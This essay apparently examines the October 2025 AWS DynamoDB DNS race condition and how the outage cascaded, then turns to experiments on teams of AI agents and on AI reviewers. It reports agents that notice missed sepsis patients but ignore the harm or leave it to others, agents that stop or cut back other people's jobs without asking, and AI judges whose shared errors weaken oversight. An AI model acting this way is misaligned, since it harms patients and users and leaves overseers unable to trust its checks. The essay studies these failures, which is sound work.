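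C already had plan 146, which should have quickly fixed the empty DNS record, but C could not install it. Every update also changed a rollback record to point to the plan that had just been in use, so that operators could quickly return to it. At step 6 that plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. All the changes in a batch had to succeed or fail together, so this error also blocked the new plan. Every later attempt by any Enactor failed for the same reason.

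### Finding and repairing the fault

The engineers who responded initially investigated the wrong cause, according to Gergely Orosz's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025), which draws on an interview with one of them, Gavin McCullagh. By coincidence, part of the network in the same region had started losing data a few seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts, and an automatic diagnosis suggested that the network explained everything. The team worked on the network until 12:26 a.m., when somebody pointed out evidence that it did not explain everything. Five minutes later they could see that the DNS records were wrong.

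The DynamoDB team had hundreds of alarms going off. One pointed directly to the cause, but Howard says it took 15 minutes to find among the rest. For this reason, he warns against adding an alarm after every incident. Faust, who wanted to throw away the alarm panel at Three Mile Island, would probably have agreed. The plans also had long random identifiers, which worked well for the software but slowed down tired people trying to tell the plans apart.

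Most of the repair tools depended on the Enactors, which were now stuck. The automation had been so reliable that nobody on the team had ever needed to overwrite these records by hand. By 1:15 the engineers had forced the right addresses into AWS's internal network, which restored some other services and the tools they needed for the rest of the repair. They then stopped the automation, deleted the broken pointer and made a new one to the rollback set of records, which still existed. DNS was correct again by 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the stored empty answers.

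The Register, a technology news site, had blamed the long outage on experienced staff leaving Amazon, but Orosz rejects this. Seven DynamoDB engineers with more than 50 years at Amazon between them joined the call. Several had helped build the Enactors. The people running the response left the diagnosis to these engineers, which is close to what Weick and his co-authors call deference to expertise. Deferring to them probably shortened the first stage of the outage, but despite their experience, the engineers had not found the flaw beforehand.

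### How the failure spread

The database was reachable again in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than fourteen. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, failed next. AWS explains that a management program must check each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and that these checks needed DynamoDB. Virtual servers already running carried on normally, but leases slowly expired during the night, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on a physical server without one.

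When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before it could finish them, and new attempts joined the queue. Waiting would not have helped. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the program handles 100 requests a minute and a request expires after 10 minutes. If 500 requests are waiting, a new one takes five minutes and succeeds, but if 5,000 are waiting, it would take 50 minutes and expires before its turn. The program then spends its time on expired requests while repeated attempts keep the queue full, even though the original fault is gone.

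Aleksey Charapko, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, studies such "metastable failures", in which a system is hard to restore even after the trigger has passed. In an interview for *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025), he compared them to a cereal box, which a small jolt can knock over but which takes much more effort to stand up again. He suspected that the AWS outage was partly metastable, and the EC2 stage fits his description well.

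AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting selected machines to empty their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. Another program then had to send network settings to the new virtual servers, and it had its own backlog. Until 10:36, many of the servers that customers started had no working connection.

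That delay disrupted the load balancers. From 5:30 a.m., some automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment because the network settings had not arrived. The checking system removed the equipment from service, restored it when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. This switching overloaded the checking system and caused delays. The delays triggered another safeguard, which moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres, removing working capacity. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 and turned the safeguard off at 9:36, which ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m.

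Some connections would have been hard to guess from a diagram of the main services. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a supporting system then began returning invalid responses about accounts, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if its responses failed, but not if they were invalid. A defect in Redshift, another AWS database, made it look up some user groups in Northern Virginia, so some customers in every AWS region could not run queries for about an hour and a half.

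The EC2 and load balancer failures fit Perrow's account of complexity and tight coupling better than the original fault does. As one service recovered, it overloaded the next, and engineers had to slow the system down before it could recover.

### Safeguards that combined to cause the failure

Every element that contributed to the original fault was there to make the system safer or more orderly.

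| Element | Purpose | Part in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three Enactors | Updates continue if one fails | They could be working on plans of very different ages |
| Lock | Changes happen one at a time | One Enactor kept losing it and fell behind |
| One-time check | Old plans do not replace new ones | The result was out of date when the Enactor used it |
| Clean-up | DNS records do not run out | It deleted the plan in use |
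| All-or-nothing updates | No change is left half finished | One impossible change blocked the good ones |
| Rollback record | Operators can undo a bad plan quickly | It had to point to a plan that no longer existed |

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity (2025), lists all of these except the check and says they sound like good design decisions to him. The danger came from having several Enactors, which strongly supports Sagan's argument about redundancy. However, each Enactor did its own job, while Sagan's guards might not.

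Running a single Enactor would have prevented the race, but that Enactor could have failed just when AWS needed to move traffic away from a damaged data centre. Alternatively, AWS could have kept one Enactor active and the others on standby, but the mechanism for deciding when a standby should take over could also have gone wrong.

In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), Hochstein argues more broadly that automation removes familiar failures and introduces others that are rarer but may be much more severe. Availability figures collected by the consultant Roman Siewko, and quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025), are consistent with this. Availability was 99.84 per cent over the year before 25 October 2025, equivalent to about 14 hours of downtime, and 99.95 per cent over five years, equivalent to about 22 hours. If both figures describe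 the same service, a single night accounts for well over half the downtime of five years. Before that night, a customer would have seen very little sign of the risk in the record.

### Could anyone have found the race?

Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of several processes reaches a step first. Gergely Orosz, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, thought it seemed easy enough to predict that one Enactor might get well ahead of another, and asked whether this had happened before. AWS has not publicly said whether it had. How easy the problem was to predict depends a great deal on the method used to look for it.

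Ordinary tests were a poor way to find this bug. Howard says a test of this code might run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers the failure. If that order came up once in ten million runs, a million runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Even a test that did fail might not help, he adds, because an engineer could run it again, see it pass and dismiss the failure as a glitch.

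The number of possible orders grows very quickly as processes and steps are added. Two processes with three steps each can interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways. Three processes with ten steps each can interleave in 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!), or about 5.6 trillion, ways. Kuhn and his co-authors had warned that tests of combined settings may work less well for software that depends on sequences, and this outage depended on the order in which steps ran.

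With a formal model, engineers can check a rare order of events without waiting for it to occur. An engineer describes the system mathematically, as a set of states and the steps between them, and writes down invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. A program called a model checker then works through every state the model can reach and reports any sequence of steps that breaks an invariant.

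Within two weeks of the outage, an outsider had found the race this way, working from AWS's public summary. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) models one Planner and two Enactors. The checker stored about 23,000 states and reported a failure that needed only four plans. The faster Enactor installs plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower one then installs plan 3, which the faster one deletes when it resumes its clean-up. A suitable invariant is simply that the plan in use must never be deleted. Younas acknowledges that he already knew what kind of failure to look for.

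The result also depends on how finely the model divides the work into steps. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+, another modelling language. The translation treated an Enactor's whole job as one uninterrupted step, so no race could occur. When Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the race appeared. A reviewer shown only the first version would have had a mathematically correct result about a model that did not match the real system.

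AWS had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but not of this one. After the outage, the team built a model in TLA+ from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. According to Howard, the model showed that the original design was correct, but the running code had departed from it over time in small details that created the race condition. He concludes that even a formal model made at the start would not necessarily have helped.

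The outside models don't contradict Howard, because they reproduce what AWS said its system did in October 2025, not what the design documents had specified years earlier. But Howard did not say which details had changed, so outsiders can't tell how obvious each change should have looked. His account of the design also relies on a simplified model, which has a fixed queue of plans instead of an endless supply.

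The next step was more useful for finding the fault. The team gave Amazon Q the model and the code that had been running that day and asked it where they differed. Some of the differences it found were simplifications in the model, which people had to recognize and set aside. Others had led to the race condition. The engineers changed the code and repeated the comparison to check the fix.

This interaction was therefore hard to find by testing, but AWS could have found it with a method it already used elsewhere. In Downer's terms it was hardly an epistemic accident, because programmers had long understood time-of-check flaws. At Three Mile Island, several people had described the danger in memos, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody at AWS had noticed this one.

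Even a perfect review of the original design would have missed the flaw, because it didn't exist yet. Catching it would have required rechecking the code against the design after each change, which until recently was slow and expensive. *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that AWS now plans to use formal methods even for systems like this one.

The work is also getting easier. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, describes an AWS tool that combines AI models with automated mathematical reasoning. It found more than 800 bugs, including race conditions, in 22 widely used open-source programs, and AWS is now applying it to DynamoDB. Brooker says that even the most advanced AI models miss such bugs when used alone, because there are too many possible orders of events to consider. AWS offers the tool to customers, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the number of possible orders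 supports it. The bugs also tended to be in code that handles errors and failures, which seldom runs but matters most when it does. The code that could not handle a missing rollback plan was of this kind.

A complete model of the Planner and the Enactors would have revealed the deleted plan but not the queue of expired leases at EC2 or the health checks that failed on healthy equipment. Those two problems caused most of the outage.

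### What AWS changed

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, finishing at 5:38 a.m. on 20 October. The team did not yet know exactly what the race was, but it could have struck any region at any time. The shutdown was safe because of how AWS had separated planning from execution: with no new plans, the DNS records stay as they are. Howard recommends looking for places where a system can freeze like this instead of producing an error, and asking how long it can stay frozen.

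DynamoDB could run for days with the automation frozen, since AWS installs capacity well before it needs it. The engineers had fixed the race condition and checked the fix by 22 October, then installed it in the first region by 24 October and in all regions by 28 October. But while frozen, the automation can't move traffic away from equipment that fails. Freezing also preserves whatever records are in place, which were working in the other regions but would have been an empty set in Northern Virginia.

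Besides fixing the race, AWS promised further protection against incorrect plans, tests of the EC2 recovery process, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Hochstein points out in Surfing Complexity that this last remedy adds more automation to improve reliability. He doesn't oppose it, but warns that it may bring new kinds of failure. For instance, if a large group of servers really does fail, the limit could keep sending them traffic for longer. He also wants companies to prepare for failures that nobody has imagined, with spare capacity, manual controls and people who know when to use them. His example is the manual switch that turned off the load balancers' safeguard.

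The most ambitious change is to divide DynamoDB into cells, which are separate copies of the service that each serve some of the customers. AWS had been dividing the service for years, but it had not yet divided the DNS management, so one bad update could affect a whole region. Each cell will now get its own DNS name, Planner and Enactors. If a region had ten equal cells, a rare race could occur in ten places, but each occurrence would cut off only a tenth of the customers. The average harm would be about the same, but an outage of the whole region from this cause would become very unlikely. A faulty software update sent to every cell at once would still take down the region.

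Howard describes several trade-offs. A simple router usually directs customers to their cells. It is easy to introduce but serves the whole region, so its failure would affect every cell. DynamoDB is instead giving each customer a separate DNS name, so the cells share very little except a list of names, but this is more complex and customers have to update their software. Smaller units also make capacity across the region harder to plan accurately. Complex systems tend to fail more often, so a company may be trading a few large outages for many small ones.

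He is undecided about another idea, separating urgent changes from routine ones. Most new plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic that could have taken hours to apply. He says the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had written fewer plans. AWS could send routine changes through a slow, careful process and keep a fast one for emergencies. But routine updates now constantly test the process that urgent ones use. Without that testing, nobody could be confident that the fast process would work in an emergency.

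## Teams of AI agents: interaction failures in experiments

Amazon's Planner and Enactors followed fixed rules, so engineers could work out afterwards exactly what each program had done. An AI agent, an AI model that acts through software tools, chooses its own steps, and developers now often have several work together. Researchers began applying both accident theories to AI before such teams were common.

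Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, looked for lessons for AI governance and warned that technologies deployed quickly across sectors, or under competitive pressure, can upset previously stable regulation. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, started instead from high-reliability organizations. He argued that wherever a mistake could be catastrophic, the people and the AI must work together as such an organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where that is impossible. For instance, police staff can check every alarm from face recognition cameras at a public event, but an officer facing an armed suspect has no time to check one from a body camera. He also advised building AI systems from several diverse models so that an error in one would matter less, which works only if the models make different mistakes.

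In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) scored Perrow's two properties from 1 to 5. They added four factors that affect whether a person can step in before an AI's mistake does harm: how long its output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state people can see, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a fault. They concede that the complexity score is partly subjective, since a process that confuses a novice can look simple to someone with experience.

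In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject part of Perrow's account. They argue that famous disasters did not come from inherently unforeseeable interactions, because people usually knew the hazards and had social, political or economic reasons not to act. Hopkins takes a similar view of Three Mile Island. But Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system, and they criticize AI developers for mostly testing the model, which is only one part. Recent experiments with teams of agents support that criticism.

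### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine agents running on the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished programs on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal.

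The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because at that average cost it could treat only 14 of the 100 patients and would therefore miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how far to put patients ahead of the budget.

In the team, a project manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. In a second job with the same structure, the agents wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. One goal was to avoid misinformation and another was to attract views, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic.

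The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first job and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. This table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average score was than the single agent's:

| Model | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
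| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. No one could have predicted the rest of the table from tests of single agents alone, or of teams on only one of the jobs.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others share it. This is much the same idea as Sagan's "social shirking". To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. In the sepsis job, agents in the ordinary team noticed the harm in only about 27 per cent of runs. Some that noticed it ignored it, explained it away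 or left it for another agent to fix.

Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. When the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points and was not statistically significant. In the news job, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of it. The researchers note that they assigned agents to teams at random but only observed how the agents behaved, so they cannot prove that teams missed patients because of the missing checks.

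The sepsis result is an interaction failure in the broad sense. A coder could finish its module exactly as instructed while the complete program sent sick patients home. It isn't a system accident in Perrow's sense, because no part had to fail. Some of the lower scores may not have been failures, since the agents had been told to consider both missed patients and cost, and a program that misses more patients costs less. But a team that never ran the complete program can hardly have made that tradeoff deliberately.

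### Naming one agent responsible

The researchers then tried having agents review one another's modules, using dedicated reviewers, and having the manager review the work. None of these reliably helped, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any module, was the most effective single change in the sepsis job. It raised the score by 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24 points gained by using a single agent. A safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, added 15 points on its own. The document did not make agents test more often, so it probably just made them more cautious. The lead and the document together worked best, adding 32 points.

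On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, giving everyone the duty to stop a dangerous operation seems to work. One likely reason is that sailors can see the deck, while a coder that never runs the complete program doesn't see any danger to respond to.

The remedies were weaker in the news job. A safety lead alone added less than 2 points, and the lead and document together recovered about 8 of the 12 points that teams had lost. In a third experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients such as one who wanted to get around sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but with an independent ethics lead, their proposals were more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

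### Agents that share a resource

The nine agents had the same instructions, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each agent served a different person and all of them drew on a scarce resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget overnight, programmers trying to get their changes into a release before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends placing a group order or booking. The study compared these teams with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone.

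In the first three settings they scored how much the group achieved. These are the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another:

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
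| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, the researchers checked whether the final order met one person's special request, such as having only a side dish. Coordinators met the request about twice as often as teams did.

With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. GPT agents and those running on Qwen, a Chinese model, also often stopped or cut back other people's jobs without asking. The group usually got more done when this happened, though the people whose jobs were affected might have objected.

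At the clinic, the problem was often that agents did not act on information they had. Some patients revealed, over several calls, the facts that made their case urgent. In 80 per cent of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed such a patient, at least one agent had ended up with all the facts. The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had likewise known about the danger at Three Mile Island but had not got anyone to act on it.

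In group orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had the message available when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. The rest of the time it acted on outdated information, as Amazon's delayed Enactor did. Even agents that had the message honoured the request only 56 to 68 per cent of the time.

Each problem needed its own remedy. A team lead helped with the computing budget at every team size. At the clinic, three instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment, raised the success rate to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, both higher than the coordinators achieved without those instructions. For the group order, rerunning the failed cases fixed 46 per cent of them for Opus 5 and 30 per cent for Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead place the order did no better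 than that, but preventing an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed 73 and 62 per cent.

Agents can also interfere with one another when they reason alike, because identical reasoning from the same evidence tends to lead them to the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services. The group could complete all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. With two of the models, groups did much better when each agent received a different number to use in deciding than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. No single agent's choice was wrong, so an inspector reviewing the agents one at a time would have found nothing to correct.

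Teams of agents can still be useful. Paliskara and colleagues point out that OpenAI used a large team of agents to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Their own experiments compared teams against a coordinator that could see everyone's requests, but people who don't know or trust one another may not have such a coordinator. They also designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the figures don't measure how often teams fail in everyday use.

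### Where agent teams belong on Perrow's chart

Teams of AI agents have several of the features that Perrow identified in complex systems. The agents share files and budgets, they learn about the state of the work indirectly, through reports and messages, and nobody fully understands how an AI model reaches a decision.

How tightly coupled a team of AI agents is depends on what it controls. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, and a team writing a program belongs in the same category. If the program is for a hospital, it can't affect patients until the hospital installs it, and until then anyone can stop, test it and start again. Agents that place orders or spend a budget have less slack, because they may not be able to undo their actions. Williams and Yampolskiy mention automated stock trading, which can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before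 an operator notices a problem. An AI planner could therefore go from loosely to tightly coupled when it finishes drafting a plan and starts carrying it out.

In other respects the theory fits these experiments badly. The accidents Perrow describes are rare and start with a failure, but these teams did badly in ordinary runs when nothing had broken. The sepsis team was about as simple as a team of nine can be and had plenty of slack. A few sentences of instruction often removed most of the problem, whereas instructions can't fix a mechanical failure such as a stuck valve. Poor organization explains the results better, as Hopkins and Kroll and colleagues would expect.

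The results look encouraging for high-reliability theory, since better organization helped. However, the researchers learned which remedies worked by running the same jobs repeatedly, which a team carrying out an unfamiliar plan once cannot do.

### Whether several AI reviewers are independent

People worried about one AI's mistakes may ask several others to check its work. The more often the AIs make the same mistakes, the less their agreement is worth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

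Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. One judge marked a small model from its own family correct on 71 per cent of questions and a more capable rival correct on 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which needed no judge, the small model scored 41 per cent and the rival 51.

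Those models are now old, but newer ones also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and estimated how many independent judges each panel was worth. Their formula is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and ten judges count as ten. If the judges always err together, *ρ* is 1 and ten judges count as one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) report the same measure for other panels:

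| Panel | Average correlation (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges using small, freely downloadable models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SynthAVE's 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row were each right about 92 per cent of the time, but they tended to be wrong on the same items. Using models from three different companies did little to prevent this. In the third row, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

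Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to a panel of six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

These figures probably understate how well AI reviewers find flaws. A panel of judges usually decides by majority, so shared errors are very damaging. But a single reviewer can expose a real flaw in a plan if someone is willing to check the finding, so a second reviewer is useful whenever it notices something the first one missed.

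In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that a Claude model had produced. Two separate reviews by the same model found 43 per cent of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models. Newer models would probably find more errors, but when two reviews together miss more than four in ten, a clean review is only modest evidence that nothing is wrong.

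### What AI reviewers can find

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is that they can do work that people don't have time for. At five minutes each, one person would need about five months to check the 9,880 groups of three steps in a 40-step plan. A hundred copies of an AI reviewer working at the same speed could finish in a little over eight hours, and could check all the groups of four in just over three days. Whether an interaction is too hard to find therefore depends on who is looking for it, and many of Perrow's examples come from a time when only people could look.

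AI can also help people search for faults more cleverly. Amazon has used it to find race conditions, which are interaction faults by definition, and to compare a formal model with the running code.

But engineers can usually confirm a suspected bug by running the program, whereas nobody can try out a chemical plant shutdown a thousand times to see which suspicions are right, so false alarms take more work to rule out. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless group in a hundred, searching all the groups of three would produce about 99 false alarms, and searching the groups of four would produce more than 900.

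A hundred copies of one model will also tend to miss the same things, because they share the same gaps and errors in their knowledge. If the model has no information about glue failing in damp joints, adding more copies will not uncover that risk. Running the complete system can sometimes reveal problems that no reviewer thought of. In the sepsis experiment, an agent could have seen that the finished program was missing sick people by running it on patient records the agent already had, but most teams never noticed the problem.

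### Random errors and failed repairs

AI agents also make mistakes at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to repeat the same mistake, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes misbehave unpredictably and cause something like industrial accidents, and that it will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

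They tested models from 2025, and their result is about the share of errors that are random, which can grow even while total error falls. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, and the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. The researchers also expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective. Their "industrial accident" also differs somewhat from Perrow's normal accident, since one agent behaving erratically would be a component failure. But in a complex, tightly coupled system, erratic agents would produce plenty of the small faults that set off larger accidents.

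The formula also shows that averaging repeated reviews from one model divides the variance by the number of reviews but leaves the bias unchanged. If a reviewer's squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, its total error is 0.20. Averaging eight reviews cuts the variance to 0.02 and the total to 0.06, but no number of reviews can bring the total below 0.04. Adding other models that share the bias will not remove it either. Averaging also has to happen before anyone acts, because an agent usually cannot undo a real action and try again.

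This is a particular problem when agents make repairs. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, considers a proposal to let AI agents respond first when a computer system fails, and call a person only if they cannot fix it. He expects some companies to do this, and the agents to fix many of the failures. But he predicts that one day they will face a failure too complex for them, try to repair it and make it worse. People would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still trying to help.

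He predicts this without estimating how often it will happen, but people have made the same kind of mistake. The crew at Three Mile Island drained water from a reactor that was already losing it. The group-order experiments suggest that agents can also work against one another. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against someone's special request.

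If the agents usually succeed, people will also get less practice. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that relying on automation makes operators less able to take over when it fails. Amazon's engineers were in that position in October 2025, when they had to manually overwrite records that the automation had always managed.

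## Approving an AI planner's plan: a worked case

A group of 12 hospitals wants to replace the computer system its doctors use to order medicines. An AI planner proposes moving all 12 in one weekend, in 40 steps, and the group's board has to decide whether to approve the plan. The hospitals, the plan and the figures about them are invented, but the hazard is real. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, was using a new record system that included medication ordering at its first site by October 2020, and the invented case can usefully be checked against its experience.

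### Where the plan belongs on Perrow's chart

Under the plan, staff stop using the old system on Friday night, and programs copy every patient's drug and allergy records into the new one on Saturday. The hospitals switch over early on Sunday. That afternoon, at step 36, the group shuts the old system down permanently, which saves a month's licence fee.

The board has to ask how complex and how tightly coupled this plan is. Deciding where hospital computing in general belongs on the chart would not help much. Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow for giving all the systems in an industry the same complexity and coupling when their designs differ.

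| Question | Answer for this plan |
|---|---|
| Do the hospitals share resources? | Yes: one list of drugs, one data link and one support team |
| Are there hidden dependencies? | Yes: laboratory results reach the dose checks over the shared link, which the plan never mentions |
| Can a step wait? | Not for long, because many patients need their next dose within hours |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes until step 36, but not afterwards |
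| Is there a substitute? | Paper charts, which many younger staff have never used |

The shared resources and the hidden dependency make the plan interactively complex. The short time limits, the shutdown and the weak substitute make it tightly coupled, especially after step 36.

Suppose step 14 of the plan pauses the laboratory results to speed up the copying. The results start flowing again on Sunday, and half an hour later step 22 turns on the new system's dose checks. Each hospital's backlog of results takes ten minutes to clear, and the shared link clears the backlogs one hospital at a time. A single hospital would be up to date before the checks began, but with 12, the last one waits two hours, and nine of them start checking doses against old results. A patient whose kidneys began to fail on Saturday could get too much of a drug that the kidneys remove.

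Every step does what the planner intended, so this is an interaction failure without a broken part. An engineer could understand the failure in minutes if someone pointed to steps 14 and 22 and the link. But the plan has 780 pairs of steps, and the link isn't one of the steps.

Some of the tight coupling is unavoidable because patients cannot wait days for their medicine, but the single weekend and the Sunday shutdown are choices. Leveson and colleagues similarly distinguish the natural process that engineers have to control from the design they build around it, which can usually be more loosely coupled. They add that looser designs are often less efficient. Here, a looser plan would require the group to pay for two systems at once.

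### What a clean review is worth

Suppose that 20 per cent of plans like this one hide a serious interaction flaw, and that a review catches 30 per cent of those flaws and raises no false alarms. Of 1,000 plans, 200 are flawed. The review catches 60 of these and passes the other 140 along with the 800 sound plans. So 140 of the 940 plans that pass, or 14.9 per cent, are flawed. In general, if *f* is the share of plans with a flaw and *c* is the share of flaws that the review catches, the flawed share of the plans that pass is

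*f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*)

| Review | Flawed share of plans that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 14.9% |
| Two such reviewers who miss the same flaws | 14.9% |
| Two such reviewers who work independently | 10.9% |
| One reviewer who catches 95% | 1.2% |

A second reviewer who found only one in ten of the flaws the first had missed would reduce the figure to 13.6 per cent. It would take nine fully independent reviewers, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw, to do at least as well as one with a 95 per cent chance, and AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. The board would usually gain more from a better method of review, such as a simulation that includes the shared link, than from another reader of the same document.

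The board also needs to estimate the catch rate. It could plant known flaws in copies of old plans and count how many the reviewers find. If they found 6 out of 20, the best estimate would be 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 54 per cent. The flawed share of the plans that pass could then be from 10 to 18 per cent, even if the board was right that 20 per cent were flawed before review. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, since they are limited to flaws that somebody has already thought of.

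An AI planner can revise and resubmit a rejected plan in minutes. If it corrects only what the reviewers flagged, repeated rounds remove the flaws they can see and leave the rest, so the board would learn little from the ninth version passing.

### How software companies sign off AI-assisted changes

Software companies make a smaller version of this decision many times a day. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and somebody reviews it before it becomes part of the main program. AI now writes changes faster than people can read them. Woodruff (2026) argues in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that if each member of a team of eight produces three times as much code as before, either reviewing becomes the whole job or people approve changes without properly checking them.

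The same thing could happen to the hospital board. If it had to review three times as many plans in the same hours, and its catch rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent as a result, the share of approved plans that were flawed would rise only from 14.9 to 18.4 per cent. But the number of flawed plans it approved would rise from 14 out of 100 reviewed to 54 out of 300.

Woodruff cites a study by the company Faros AI of about 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent on teams that used AI heavily. Those teams may have differed from others in other ways, and Woodruff concedes that nobody can point to one outage caused by AI-written code.

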